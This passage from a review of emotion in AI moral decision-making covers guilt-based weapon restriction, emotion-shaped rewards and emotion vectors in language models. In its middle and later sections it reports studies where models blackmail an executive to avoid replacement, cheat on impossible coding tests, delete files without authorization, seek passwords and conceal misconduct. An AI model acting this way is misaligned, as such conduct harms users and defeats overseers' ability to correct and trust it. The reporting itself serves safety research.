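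lead > e · (w₁|d₁| + w₂|d₂| + … + wₙ|dₙ|)

For the care robot, silence scores 0.2 and telling scores −0.2, so silence leads by 0.4. The two actions differ by 2 on each norm, so the sum is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 2 = 2. Any *e* below 0.4 / 2 = 0.2 is safe. At *e* = 0.2, both weights could reach 0.48 and the actions would tie. If only the harm-prevention weight can move, the sum is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 and the limit rises to 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5.

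A designer can check this limit without knowing which emotion will occur or why. If there are several alternatives, the designer compares the best action with each and uses the smallest limit. The cap must apply to the original weight, not to the current one. If five frights each raised the current weight by 10%, the total increase would be 61%, enough to make the robot tell the family.

No practical cap protects very close cases. With weights of 0.51 and 0.49, the limit in the same dilemma would be only 2%. A cap of 10% would still let emotion reverse the verdict whenever the larger weight was less than about 22% above the smaller one. The driver's assistant had a similar weakness, since a small change in its emotion weight determined whether it obeyed. One solution is to have the agent calculate the limit for each case and, if the cap exceeds it, ask a person to decide.

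A cap also can't correct the original weights. If 0.6 is too much weight for confidentiality, the cap may prevent a justified fear from changing a bad verdict.

Finally, the bound assumes that emotion changes only the weights. Suppose fear leads the robot to conclude that the patient wasn't serious about privacy, so that neither action satisfies or breaks the confidentiality norm. Telling would then win, 0.4 to −0.4, even though both weights are unchanged. A designer also needs to make sure emotion can't remove norms from the comparison.

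### Decay and filters

Decay limits how long an emotion-like state lasts. If the robot's fear halves every hour, the 60% increase falls below the 50% tipping point after about 16 minutes. The robot would tell the family if it made the decision after ten minutes but stay silent if it made it after twenty, even if nothing about the patient had changed. Fear also decays at the same rate whatever caused it, so fear of a broken stair fades while the stair is still broken.

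*The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* (2026) argues for giving language models longer-lasting states that would carry emotional memories from one conversation to the next. These might protect a model from gradual escalation, where each request goes only slightly further than the last. But the paper warns that a single bad experience could make an agent avoid a whole type of task, regardless of how often such tasks go wrong, and that biased experience could build up into "emotional prejudice".

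A filter checks whether an emotion's cause belongs to the current case before letting the emotion affect the decision. It is the only safeguard in the table that distinguishes fear about the patient from fear about the smoke alarm. Relevance is hard to judge, however. If another patient fell on the same model of stairlift, a narrow filter would discard that useful warning, but a broad one might admit fears that have little to do with this patient. Even a perfect filter would admit integral emotions that distort the decision, such as fear exaggerated by a graphic description. The agent could also repeat each decision with its emotion-like state set to neutral. If the verdict changed, the agent would have to identify a fact about the case that justified the change.

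Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner (2019), in *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI*, planned a robot that would take almost the opposite approach, applying several ethical theories and using moral emotions to select which one to follow when they conflicted. They expected the same situation to produce different emotions depending on mood or on how patient someone felt that day. This variation could help the robot imitate typical human choices, one of their aims, but would make its verdicts less stable.

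### Emotion for display only

A robot can show emotion without using it to make decisions. In a hand-built robot, designers can connect the emotion program to the voice and face but not to the decision-making. Language models are harder to divide this way because the same network produces both the tone and the content. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) describes models trained on replies that sounded warmer but were meant to keep every factual detail. The models still became less reliable and more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear.

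Even if the separation works, the robot's display of emotion can affect the user. In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, Arkin warns that artificial emotions encourage people to become attached to machines. *Affective AI Safety* (2026) adds that AI systems can change people's feelings in ways that seem natural to them, which makes the harm hard to detect. If the care robot sounds alarmed, the patient may agree to tell the family after all, even though the robot's verdict has not changed.

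### The ethical adaptor

The best-known design of this kind uses guilt to restrict an agent after it has done harm. Arkin and Patrick Ulam introduced it in *An ethical adaptor* (2009), and the 2016 account describes it in detail. The adaptor belongs to the same military architecture as the governor. After each attack, the robot compares the damage it predicted with the damage it or nearby forces observed. If the observed damage exceeds the prediction by more than a set margin, the robot's guilt increases. Criticism from operators or friendly forces can also increase it.

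Arkin and Ulam adapted a psychological model by Smits and De Boeck that estimates how likely a person is to feel guilty. The adaptor uses a similar formula for the amount of guilt:

added guilt = a · (σ₁n₁ + σ₂n₂ + σ₃n₃ + σ₄n₄ + τ − θ)

Each *n* measures one kind of harm, and each σ is the weight of that harm. The robot's guilt threshold is θ, and τ depends on input from the operator. The scaling factor *a* is 1 for missions of low military importance, 0.75 for medium and 0.5 for high.

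| Harm | Weight (σ) in the demonstration |
|---|---|
| Friendly casualties | infinite |
| Noncombatant casualties | 1 |
| Noncombatant casualties beyond what military necessity allows | 50 |
| Damage to civilian buildings beyond what military necessity allows | 25 |

Guilt can't decrease during a mission unless an operator overrides the adaptor. As guilt rises, it disables one class of weapons after another, starting with the most destructive. At the maximum, the robot can no longer use any weapon, though it can still do reconnaissance. The restrictions last until an operator overrides them or people review the mission afterwards.

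Arkin and colleagues demonstrated the adaptor in a simulation with an unmanned helicopter that carried guided bombs, missiles and a chain gun. The helicopter bombed an enemy unit after predicting no civilian harm, but the attack killed two noncombatants and badly damaged a building. For a mission of medium importance, with τ and θ left out, the attack added 0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75 to the helicopter's guilt, which disabled the bombs. Its missile attack on the next target killed more noncombatants, raising its guilt to the maximum of 100 and disabling its remaining weapons.

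The demonstration shows that the mechanism works as programmed, but not that the robot would do less harm in a real mission. Arkin and colleagues say they chose all the numbers arbitrarily, but the numbers matter. An unforeseen civilian death within the military allowance adds only 0.75 to guilt on this mission, so it would take 134 such deaths to disable every weapon. Military importance also reduces guilt twice, first by allowing more damage and then through the scaling factor.

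The infinite weight also needs special handling. With no friendly casualties, the formula multiplies zero by infinity, which is undefined. In standard computer arithmetic, comparing an undefined result with a threshold gives "false", so a program that implemented the formula literally might never disable a weapon. The simulation evidently avoided this, since it produced a guilt value of 57.75.

In his final report to the US Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, Arkin (2009) calls the guilt model a proof of concept. The same project surveyed military personnel, policymakers, roboticists and the public. Of the respondents, 49% thought guilt would be beneficial in a military robot, while 75% opposed anger. Arkin later told the science writer Paul Hyman that he didn't know whether the Department of Defense planned to use the architecture. The 2016 account describes a planned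 review after each mission that could turn the causes of guilt into new prohibitions, but the team had not built it.

### Emotion that can only restrict

The adaptor is safer than the care robot's fear in one important way, which is that it can only remove actions from the permitted set. Mistaken guilt may therefore stop the robot from doing something useful, but it can't lead the robot to do something that its norms would otherwise forbid.

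A rule that emotion may only raise norm weights doesn't offer the same protection. The care robot broke a confidence because its fear raised the weight of harm prevention. In a weighted sum, strengthening one norm makes it easier to break the norms that oppose it. Designers who want emotion to add caution should therefore let it restrict actions directly.

But restricting an agent's actions is safe only if the remaining actions are safe. Suppose a care robot gives a patient the wrong dose, and guilt then disables its medicine dispenser. A patient with diabetes might miss an insulin injection. The adaptor has a similar problem because it groups weapons by destructive power, not accuracy. If it disables a precise bomb and leaves a less accurate weapon, the next attack could endanger more bystanders, and if it disables every weapon, the robot can't protect anyone.

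Anthropic advises Claude to raise concerns before it begins a task, just as a surgeon should decline an operation rather than stop partway through. A guilt threshold that halts a medical procedure partway could do more harm than finishing the procedure or never starting it. Because criticism increases the adaptor's guilt, someone posing as a friendly soldier might disarm the robot with false complaints.

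In *Regret Dominates Surprise* (2026), designers identify situations likely to lead to regret and set thresholds before the agent starts work. If warning signs appear during operation, the agent restricts its tactics, deliberates more carefully, or hands the decision to a person, rather than simply stopping. The method is intended for high-stakes settings such as elderly care. Handing over a decision only helps if someone can respond in time, so a robot working alone at night would still need a safe default.

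### Guilt and empathy as training rewards

Designers can also use a moral emotion only during training. The agent loses reward for harming others and learns to behave as if it expected guilt. It doesn't need a guilt-like state when it makes decisions, so there may be no guilt from one case to affect an unrelated one. But what it learned becomes part of its general behaviour, so designers can't easily limit or switch off the effect.

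Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, tried to set the size of the penalty using human data. In an earlier brain-imaging study, 40 people chose between a sure payment and a lottery, sometimes for themselves alone and sometimes for a partner too, and regularly rated their happiness. Mehta and Shah estimated how much more a participant's happiness fell after a partner's bad result when the participant had made the choice than when the partner had, and used that estimate, 1.118, as the guilt weight.

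They then trained pairs of agents to make similar choices. If an agent gambled and its partner received less than the lottery's average payout, the agent lost reward in proportion to the shortfall and the guilt weight. In the original study, people chose the safe option for themselves and a partner 48% of the time.

| Guilt weight | Safe choices | Total return for both agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 22.7 |
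| 0.5 | 15% | 20.4 |
| 1 | 40% | 20.1 |
| 1.118, from human data | 46% | 18.4 |

The close match may be a coincidence. The standard error of the guilt weight was 7.39, more than six times the estimate, so the data are compatible with no guilt or with far more. The units also differ, because the human figure measures points of happiness per bad result, while the agents' penalty multiplies that figure by an amount of money. Mehta and Shah ran the training only once for each weight. They also tried no weight above 1.118, so a larger one might have matched people even better.

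Mehta and Shah found that the agents without guilt had the highest total return, which they call social welfare. They attribute this to the absence of a penalty, so the measure may count guilt itself as a loss. If so, it would not reliably show how much the agents earned.

Empathy can serve as a reward in a similar way. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, trained agents to keep an internal state in balance, as an animal must keep itself fed. In three simple environments, agents helped a partner only when its distress also affected their own state, not when they could merely observe it. Agents could also learn to infer a partner's distress from its outward signs if the partner was similar enough to them.

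Similarity between agents also matters in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026), where each agent sees what the others do but not the rewards they receive, so it estimates those rewards with its own model. If the others' preferences differ from its own, it estimates what it would receive in their place instead of what they actually receive. A care robot that gained nothing from privacy could therefore conclude that revealing a patient's secret would not harm the patient.

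*RLVER* (2025) trains a language model in conversations with a simulated user, and the model's reward is the user's final emotion score divided by 100. This may teach the model to comfort people, but it could also reward false reassurance, which might make a patient at serious risk of a fall feel better.

Any reward meant to enforce a moral norm can teach an agent to score well without following the norm. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) discusses this problem for moral rewards that designers write by hand. It suggests learning the reward from human feedback or deriving it from formal logic, though a reward derived from logic alone wouldn't include people's moral feedback. For example, if a guilt penalty depends on the harm an agent detects, the agent could reduce the penalty by causing less harm or by checking for harm less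 often.

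## How do emotion representations affect what language models do?

Designers built emotion into the agents described so far by choosing a formula, a threshold or a training penalty. Large language models instead develop internal patterns that correspond to fear, guilt and desperation as they learn from text. Researchers can change how often a model cheats or resorts to blackmail by strengthening or weakening these patterns.

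### Emotion learned from text

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) traces these patterns to the two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous collection of mostly human writing. Representing people's emotions helps it predict, because a frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one and a desperate character makes different choices from a calm one. The model can also learn from this text what tends to cause desperation and what desperate people tend to do. In Anagnou and colleagues' simulation, by contrast, evolution had to build the links from events to mood and from mood to action.

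In the second stage, post-training, developers teach the model to answer as a particular character, usually an AI assistant. Anthropic, where Sofroniew and colleagues work, calls its character Claude and trains it to be helpful, honest and harmless. But developers can't specify what the character should do in every situation, and the model may rely on what it has learned about people in situations they didn't cover. For example, an assistant that keeps failing at a task might cut corners as a desperate employee would, even though developers didn't train it to.

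Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, adds that the patterns come from pretraining and that post-training changes when they become active. Post-training made the patterns for "broody", "gloomy" and "reflective" more active in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model studied, and those for intense emotions such as "enthusiastic" and "exasperated" less active.

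### Finding 171 emotion vectors

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and processes them in a series of layers. At each layer, the model's activity for a token is a long list of numbers. An emotion vector is a direction in this activity that corresponds to an emotion concept. Sofroniew and colleagues extracted 171 emotion vectors in four steps.

1. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write one-paragraph stories in which a character experiences a given emotion, with 12 stories on each of 100 topics. That makes 1,200 stories per emotion and about 205,000 in total.
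2. They fed the stories back into the model and averaged its activity over each one, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be clear.
3. For each emotion, they averaged these results and subtracted the average across all emotions, which removes whatever the stories have in common.
4. They removed the main directions in which activity varied on emotionally neutral text, because these could affect the measurements for reasons unrelated to emotion.

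In the third step, if the activity consisted of only two numbers, and desperate stories averaged (5, 2) while all stories averaged (3, 3), the vector for "desperate" would be the difference, (2, −1). Researchers can then measure how far the activity on new text points in this direction. They can also add or subtract a multiple of the vector while the model runs, which is called steering, and see how its behaviour changes.

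Each emotion vector was most active in passages that expressed its emotion, even in documents not used to extract it. The vectors also responded to situations that didn't name an emotion, such as a user who had forgotten their mother's birthday. In a more demanding test, a cheerful user reports taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for help getting more. When Sofroniew and colleagues raised the dose from 1,000 to a life-threatening 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active in the later layers, even though the user claimed to feel great. This response resembles an appraisal because it depends on the danger of the dose, not on the emotion in the user's words.

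The arrangement of the vectors also resembles human ratings of emotions. Their main axis of variation had a correlation of 0.81 with how pleasant people find each emotion, and the second had a correlation of 0.66 with how intense, or arousing, they find it. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising, because a much simpler model of word meanings might produce a similar arrangement. The resemblance suggests that the vectors are sensible, but doesn't show whether they affect behaviour.

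### Preferences among 64 activities

Sofroniew and colleagues first tested the effects of emotion representations using 64 activities, which ranged from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. They asked the model to choose between every pair, in both orders, and converted its 4,032 choices into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. Being trusted scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374 and the fraud 583. The model tended to prefer activities that activated its representation of "blissful" (a correlation of 0.71) and to avoid those that activated its representation of "hostile" (−0.74).

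They then steered the model with emotion vectors while it read half of the activities, leaving the other half unsteered. They scaled each vector to half the average size of the model's activations at that layer, a strength of 0.5. "Blissful" raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the standard Elo scale, if the model had been equally likely to choose either of two activities, a rise of 212 would make it choose the steered one about 77% of the time, and a fall of 303 about 15%. Across the 35 emotions they tested, the vectors most closely correlated with preference also had the largest effects.

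This is closer to changing how good one option looks than to changing a norm weight, because the push applied only to the words describing particular activities. The care robot's revised estimate of one patient's danger is a similar case.

Stated preferences also do not reliably predict behaviour. Eleos AI Research, an outside group, assessed a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, and found that the model's reports of which harmless tasks it preferred only weakly predicted which ones it would choose. The model's system card, Anthropic's report on its tests of the new model, describes these choices.

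### Blackmail and cheating

The experiments on conduct bear more directly on moral decisions. In one, the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns from the company's email that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. Anthropic reports that the "desperate" vector first became active when the model read the executive's pleas to a colleague to keep quiet. Its activation rose again when the model reasoned about its own situation, with seven minutes left, and decided on blackmail.

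Without steering, the model chose blackmail in 22% of runs across similar scenarios. Steering towards "desperate" raised the rate, and steering towards "calm" lowered it. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026), which builds on the study, gives the steered rates as 72% and zero. All these figures come from an early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the released version rarely blackmails. The 72% also depends on how strongly the researchers steered the model, so it doesn't measure how much desperation contributes without steering.

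The second experiment used programming tasks that the model couldn't complete honestly. In one, it had to add up a list of numbers faster than any correct general solution could. The model wrote a shortcut based on a mathematical property that all the test lists shared, so it passed the tests but would fail on other lists. This kind of cheating is called reward hacking. The "desperate" vector rose with each failed attempt, peaked when the model considered cheating and fell once the shortcut passed. Steering towards "desperate" increased cheating, from about 5% to about 70% according to secondary accounts, and steering towards "calm" reduced it.

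The model's text did not always reveal the emotion. When the researchers weakened "calm", the model cheated more and wrote outbursts in capital letters. When they strengthened "desperate", cheating rose just as much, but in some runs the reasoning stayed composed and methodical. The designs that use emotion only for display assume that expression and decision can be separate. They were separate in these runs, but the emotion affected the decision instead of the display.

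Other emotions had less regular effects. A moderate push towards anger increased blackmail, but under a strong push the model told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. Judged by blackmail rates alone, strong anger would look safer than moderate anger. Weakening the "nervous" vector also increased blackmail, perhaps because it removed some hesitation. Sofroniew and colleagues also found that the vectors influenced sycophancy, with a trade-off between sycophancy and harshness, so steering a model away from flattery may make it needlessly unkind.

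### The emotion of a passage

Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotion vectors such as "desperate" represent whichever emotion matters for the current or upcoming text, rather than a lasting mood that builds up in the model. That emotion may belong to the user, the assistant or a character in a story. In prompts where the user's emotion differed from the one the assistant should express, readings of the vectors at the end of the user's message barely correlated with those just before the reply (0.11). The readings just before the reply predicted the emotion in the reply well (0.87).

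The researchers found no lasting pattern of activity representing the assistant's own emotional state. The model can still attend to earlier tokens, so it may be able to compute such a state when required. In one test, a user says that their marriage has been "really hard" or "really good" lately, then describes an anniversary party in identical words. In the later layers, the difference between the two versions carried over into the description of the party and was large just before the reply.

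The carry-over is useful here because a couple in trouble may need different advice about a party. An emotion carried over from an unrelated earlier topic would be incidental, like the care robot's fear after the smoke alarm. The anniversary test can't show whether the model filters out such emotions.

Steering resembles showing people a comedy clip before the footbridge dilemma, because it changes only the emotion vector and leaves the emails, the affair and the deadline the same. Any extra blackmail is therefore a distortion by definition. Strohminger's warning about induced emotions also applies, since steering throughout a passage may put the model into a state it would never enter by itself. In unsteered runs, desperation and blackmail occur together, and steering shows that the vector can affect blackmail, but neither finding shows how much of the original 22% blackmail rate was due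 to desperation.

### Why an emotion vector is not a norm weight

In the care robot, a designer can read the weight of confidentiality before and after a fright. Nobody has found a stored number in Claude for how much the norm against blackmail counts, let alone seen desperation change it. (The network's own parameters are also called weights, but steering leaves those unchanged.) What researchers have measured is behaviour, and several changes inside the model could produce the same rise in blackmail:

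- The norm against threatening people counts for less.
- Avoiding replacement counts for more.
- The model expects blackmail to be more likely to work.
- It spends less time thinking before it acts.
- It continues the story as human writers tend to continue stories about desperate characters.

The odd effect of anger is compatible with weights, although it may look like evidence against them. Suppose anger raises the weight *w* that an agent puts on punishing the executive, and that doing nothing scores 0, blackmail scores 2w − 1 and telling everyone scores 4w − 4. As *w* rises steadily, the agent does nothing below 0.5, blackmails between 0.5 and 1.5, and tells everyone above 1.5, which reproduces the whole pattern. But the effect doesn't settle the matter, because strong anger could also produce it by making the model stop planning ahead and fail to account for the fact that a secret is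 useful only while it stays secret.

Running the CNI model's four versions of each dilemma with and without steering could help show whether the vector weakens a norm or makes the model more likely to act in general. This matters to designers because a cap on norm weights would work only if the vector changes such a weight.

### Replications in smaller models

Models other than Claude also have emotion vectors. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) describes extracting them in the same way from two small models that anyone can download, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Their main axis also ran from unpleasant to pleasant emotions, with correlations of up to 0.76 and 0.83. The researchers used stories written by both models to distinguish a model's own structure from quirks of the stories. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, steering changed the output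 of every model tested, from 124 million to 3 billion parameters. Some of the changes had little to do with emotional behaviour. Qwen, a multilingual model, began producing Chinese, and a version of Gemma produced emoji.

Lin, Du and colleagues tested whether steering moves models' choices in the direction that research on people predicts, in *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* (2026). They built scenarios around seven games from economics, including the prisoner's dilemma and the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. They derived their vectors for anger, joy, fear, disgust, sadness and surprise from people's descriptions of real events.

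They used two measures. Drift is how far steering moves a choice, as a share of the possible range. Aligned drift counts the same movement as positive if it goes the way human studies predict and negative if it goes the other way. Suppose a model can offer between 0 and 10 coins and anger should lower the offer. If anger moves one offer from 5 to 3 and another from 5 to 7, the average drift is 0.2 but the average aligned drift is zero.

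Lin and colleagues also tried random vectors with no emotional meaning. The table shows results for four of the 23 models in their main comparison, averaged over the games. For these results, the models reasoned step by step before choosing.

| Model | Drift, emotion vectors | Drift, random vector | Aligned drift, emotion vectors | Aligned drift, random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.283 | 0.291 | 0.067 | 0.004 |
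| Zamba2 2.7B | 0.329 | 0.336 | 0.062 | 0.003 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.376 | 0.384 | 0.061 | 0.008 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 0.246 | 0.252 | 0.000 | 0.001 |

In all 23 models, a random vector moved choices slightly further than the emotion vectors did. The size of the change is therefore no evidence that a model responds to emotion, because almost any disturbance this large changes its choices. The emotional content shows only in the direction of the change, where its effect is small and varies between models. Gemma's choices moved as much as those of many other models, but in no particular direction. Combinations of game and emotion for which human studies predict nothing count as zero, which lowers the averages somewhat. Models matched human patterns most clearly when deciding whether to accept an offer in the ultimatum game, and several went against those patterns in a bidding game where players keep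 raising their bids to avoid a loss.

The vectors also may not have induced the intended emotions. Lin and colleagues steered one layer of the Qwen2.5 models at a time and asked which emotion the model was in. At a strength of 1, "anger" became the favoured answer in 20 of 88 layers, but "fear" and "sadness" did in none. The main experiments used strengths from 0.6 to 1.5 and steered a third of the layers at once, which has a larger combined effect. Even so, the fear results need more caution than the anger results.

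Reasoning step by step increased drift in 18 of the 23 models, and in the Qwen3 models longer reasoning went with larger changes. Lin and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning gives an early bias more chances to build up. They also trained a simple program to spot reasoning that seemed affected by emotion and asked the model to reconsider those answers. This reduced drift only slightly, from 0.283 to 0.264 in Llama-3.2 3B, for example.

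### When calm makes things worse

A calmer model may not always be a safer one, despite what the Claude results might suggest. *Emotion steering moves cheat*, a post by an independent researcher, describes an experiment on Gemma-2-2B, which has 2 billion parameters. In the experiment, the model has failed a coding test seven times and faces shutdown if it fails again. Steering it towards calm and confidence raised the rate at which it faked a passed test from 26% to 44%, and steering it the other way lowered the rate to 4%. When the model could cheat by copying a stored answer instead, steering it towards calm and confidence reduced cheating from 46% to 8%, and steering it the other way reduced cheating to zero.

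This is weak evidence. The forum LessWrong automatically rejected the post under its rule against AI-assisted writing, and the two AI judges that labelled the answers agreed only moderately on what counted as cheating. With 50 runs in each condition, the rise from 26% to 44% falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Calm may not be the cause either, since the cheating rate was 22% when the model was steered towards calm alone. Confidence is a more likely cause, which would fit the finding that Claude blackmailed more when researchers weakened "nervous".

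Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, provides stronger evidence. The company studied cases in which the model, working as a programming agent, took destructive actions the user hadn't authorized, such as deleting files or overwriting a colleague's work. Researchers cut off records of real sessions just before the destructive step and let the model continue many times with different vectors added. Adding vectors for "peaceful" and "relaxed" increased destructive actions. Adding vectors for frustration, paranoia, or traits such as "perfectionist" and "cautious" reduced them. Without added vectors, positive emotion vectors were also more active before destructive actions than before harmless pauses for thought.

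Although negative emotion seems to prevent one kind of misconduct, it also seems to precede another. The same system card reports that desperation and frustration rose when the model kept failing at a task, sometimes before it cheated. In one session, a tool returned no output and the model tried 847 times to work around the problem, while its "desperate" representation gradually strengthened.

| Model | Behaviour | Steered towards | Result |
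|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, early version | blackmail | calm | falls |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | cheating on impossible tests | calm | falls |
| Gemma-2-2B | faking a passed test | calm and confident | rises from 26% to 44% |
| Gemma-2-2B | copying a stored answer | calm and confident | falls from 46% to 8% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | destructive actions | peaceful or relaxed | rises |

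These results are compatible because the models and the temptations differ. A model about to delete a file can easily proceed unless something gives it a reason to stop, while a model given an impossible task has no honest way to complete it and may try any alternative. Anthropic's explanation of the destructive actions fits this: positive emotion vectors made the model less likely to stop and think, and thinking usually made it notice the risk. If so, emotion acts here on the choice itself by cutting the comparison short, without necessarily reducing the weight of any norm. It also means that step-by-step reasoning was protective in this model, although it increased the effect of emotion in most of Lin and colleagues' small models.

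The system card also describes a training session in which the model had to delete some files but, because of a bug, had no tool for deleting them. While it considered emptying them instead, a pattern that Anthropic labels "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active, but the model emptied them anyway. Arkin and Ulam's ethical adaptor takes a weapon away when guilt is high enough, whereas a guilt representation in a language model is one influence among many and may not stop the model from acting.

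A related pattern, for unsafe and risky code, had opposite effects at different strengths. In one session where the model was hunting for passwords it had no right to use, a push towards this pattern made it stop and refuse. In some other settings, a moderate push increased misconduct and only a stronger one led to refusal. Anthropic suggests that weak activation evokes the forbidden idea, while strong activation also evokes the disapproval attached to it.

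### Emotions or situations?

In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, Peiris (2026) suggests that these results may instead come from the model representing the kind of situation it is in, such as being stuck with few options, having a clear path or hiding a known violation. People describe such situations in emotional language, so a vector extracted from emotional stories will pick up part of this representation. Steering with the vector would then work by changing how the model represents its situation, and it would fail when the emotion doesn't match the situation. Peiris points out that "paranoid" is an emotional state and "perfectionist" a personality trait, yet both made Mythos Preview more careful, perhaps because both suggest a situation that calls for care.

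This is a serious possibility, since the extraction method can't separate an emotion from the situations that usually cause it. Some of the supporting arguments are weaker. When Mythos Preview tried to prove an unprovable inequality, "hopeful" and "satisfied" rose as it presented a false proof. Peiris finds this odd for an emotion because the model had achieved nothing, but people are often satisfied with false proofs, because emotions depend on what someone believes about a situation. Peiris also writes that steering towards desperation changed the model's tone but not its behaviour. Anthropic reported nearly the opposite, that cheating rose and in some runs the tone stayed composed.

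The two readings may also be more similar than they seem. Peiris suggests that a situational representation would include how severe the constraints are and whether the consequences can be reversed. Appraisal theories explain emotions in terms of much the same variables. For norm weighting, it is more useful to ask whether the pattern reflects facts about the case, such as a real deadline, or only the emotional language around them.

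*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) compares Claude's emotion vectors with emotion in animals and people and finds only a partial match. Each human emotion has variable patterns in the brain rather than one consistent signature. Human emotions also reorganize attention, motivation and the speed of decisions, whereas Claude's vectors mainly adjust its output. Results from Mythos Preview slightly weaken the point about speed, because emotion vectors changed how often that model stopped to think. Sofroniew and colleagues use "functional emotions" to mean patterns of behaviour and explicitly make no claim about experience.

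How far developers can rely on emotion vectors as a warning system depends on which reading is right. Anthropic proposes monitoring them, so that a spike in desperation or panic prompts a closer look at the model's behaviour. It also advises against training models to hide emotional expression, because this might teach them to conceal the state without removing it. But the system card uses other tools to analyse the episodes in which Mythos Preview concealed its misconduct, and reports no emotion readings for them. Peiris suggests measuring the vectors in those episodes. If they stayed flat while patterns for concealment were active, monitoring emotion vectors alone would miss some of the most dangerous behaviour.

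Emotion readings also depend on who seems to be asking. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Fable and Mythos* that a later model, Mythos 5, showed more joy and tranquillity and less sadness and fear when a question was introduced as coming from Anthropic's model welfare team. Since the vectors follow the current passage, a friendly introduction could easily shift them without changing how the model behaves later, such as when it is working unsupervised on a failing test.

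## Do emotions described in a case change language models' moral judgments?

Few people can steer a language model's internal activity, but anyone who asks one for moral advice can mention how they felt. A father might write that he cut off his teenage daughter's internet access, and add that he did it in anger. If mentioning his anger changes the model's verdict, that detail may have distorted the model's judgment or given it relevant information about the father.

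In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) measured how emotions described in a case changed the moral judgments of seven models. They used 4,678 everyday situations involving norms that people disagree about, taken from a Reddit forum where people ask others to judge something they did. They also used 1,008 claims about what someone deserves or may expect from the ETHICS benchmark, which labels each claim reasonable or unreasonable.

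OpenAI's GPT-5.1 chose a positive and a negative emotion to suit each case from a list of 12, and added each to a separate version of the text without giving a reason for the emotion. The positive version of the father's case read "Feeling relief, I completely cut my teenage daughter from the internet", and the negative version began with "Feeling sadness". Each model then rated the neutral, positive and negative versions from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable).

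### How far the ratings moved

The table shows the average change from the neutral version in the everyday situations. It also gives the averages without relief and remorse, which often had the opposite effect to the other emotions in their group.

| Model | Positive emotions | Without relief | Negative emotions | Without remorse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | +1.24 | −1.15 | −1.46 |
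| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | +1.24 | −0.52 | −0.98 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.90 | +0.12 | −0.04 |
| Qwen-3-30B | +0.64 | +1.01 | +0.15 | −0.38 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | +0.60 | −0.45 | −0.68 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | +0.23 | −0.24 | −0.47 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.12 | +0.01 | −0.17 | −0.37 |

Positive emotions raised the average rating in six models, and negative emotions lowered it in five. Ratings from the more capable models generally shifted less, and those from GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash hardly changed. The shifts were about as large in a separate set of situations where most people agree on the norm, so they aren't limited to cases where a model is undecided.

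The average change understates how much individual ratings change, because increases and decreases cancel out. Negative emotions lowered Llama-3.1-8B's ratings by only 0.52 points on average, but they changed more than a fifth of its ratings by three points or more.

The models responded to more than how pleasant an emotion is. Remorse is unpleasant, yet it tended to make them rate an act as more acceptable. Saim and Jiang suggest that the models learned to treat remorse as an admission of wrongdoing, which often earns forgiveness. Relief is pleasant but could lower ratings, perhaps because it implies that the narrator expected trouble. Pride and joy sometimes lowered them too, and taking pride in a questionable act may well seem callous. Compassion raised ratings more than any other emotion.

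Comparisons between emotions are less reliable than the overall averages, because GPT-5.1 matched the emotions to the cases. If it gave remorse mostly to the worst acts, for example, the ratings of those acts had more room to rise.

### Collapse and flip

The claims about what people deserve come in contrast sets, groups of four that differ only in the reason given. In one set, a woman feels justified in expecting her boyfriend to take her to dinner. Two versions give a reasonable justification (it is their anniversary, or her birthday) and two give an unreasonable one (his brother has died, or she cheated on him). All four get the same pair of emotions.

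Saim and Jiang subtract the average rating of the two unreasonable claims from the average rating of the two reasonable ones. They call an emotion's effect a collapse if it reduces the absolute value of this gap, and a flip if it changes the gap's sign. The ratings below are invented, but the averages for the neutral and remorse versions come from an example in their paper.

| Reason for expecting dinner | Neutral | With pride | With remorse |
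|---|---|---|---|
| Anniversary (reasonable) | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Birthday (reasonable) | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| His brother died (unreasonable) | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| She cheated on him (unreasonable) | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Gap between the averages | 5.5 − 3 = 2.5 | 6 − 4.5 = 1.5 | 4 − 4.5 = −0.5 |

Pride shrinks the gap from 2.5 to 1.5, which is a collapse but not a flip, because the reasonable claims still score higher. Remorse causes both a collapse and a flip, because the unreasonable claims score higher. The next table gives the shares of contrast sets with a collapse and with a flip.

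| Model | Collapse, positive | Collapse, negative | Flip, positive | Flip, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
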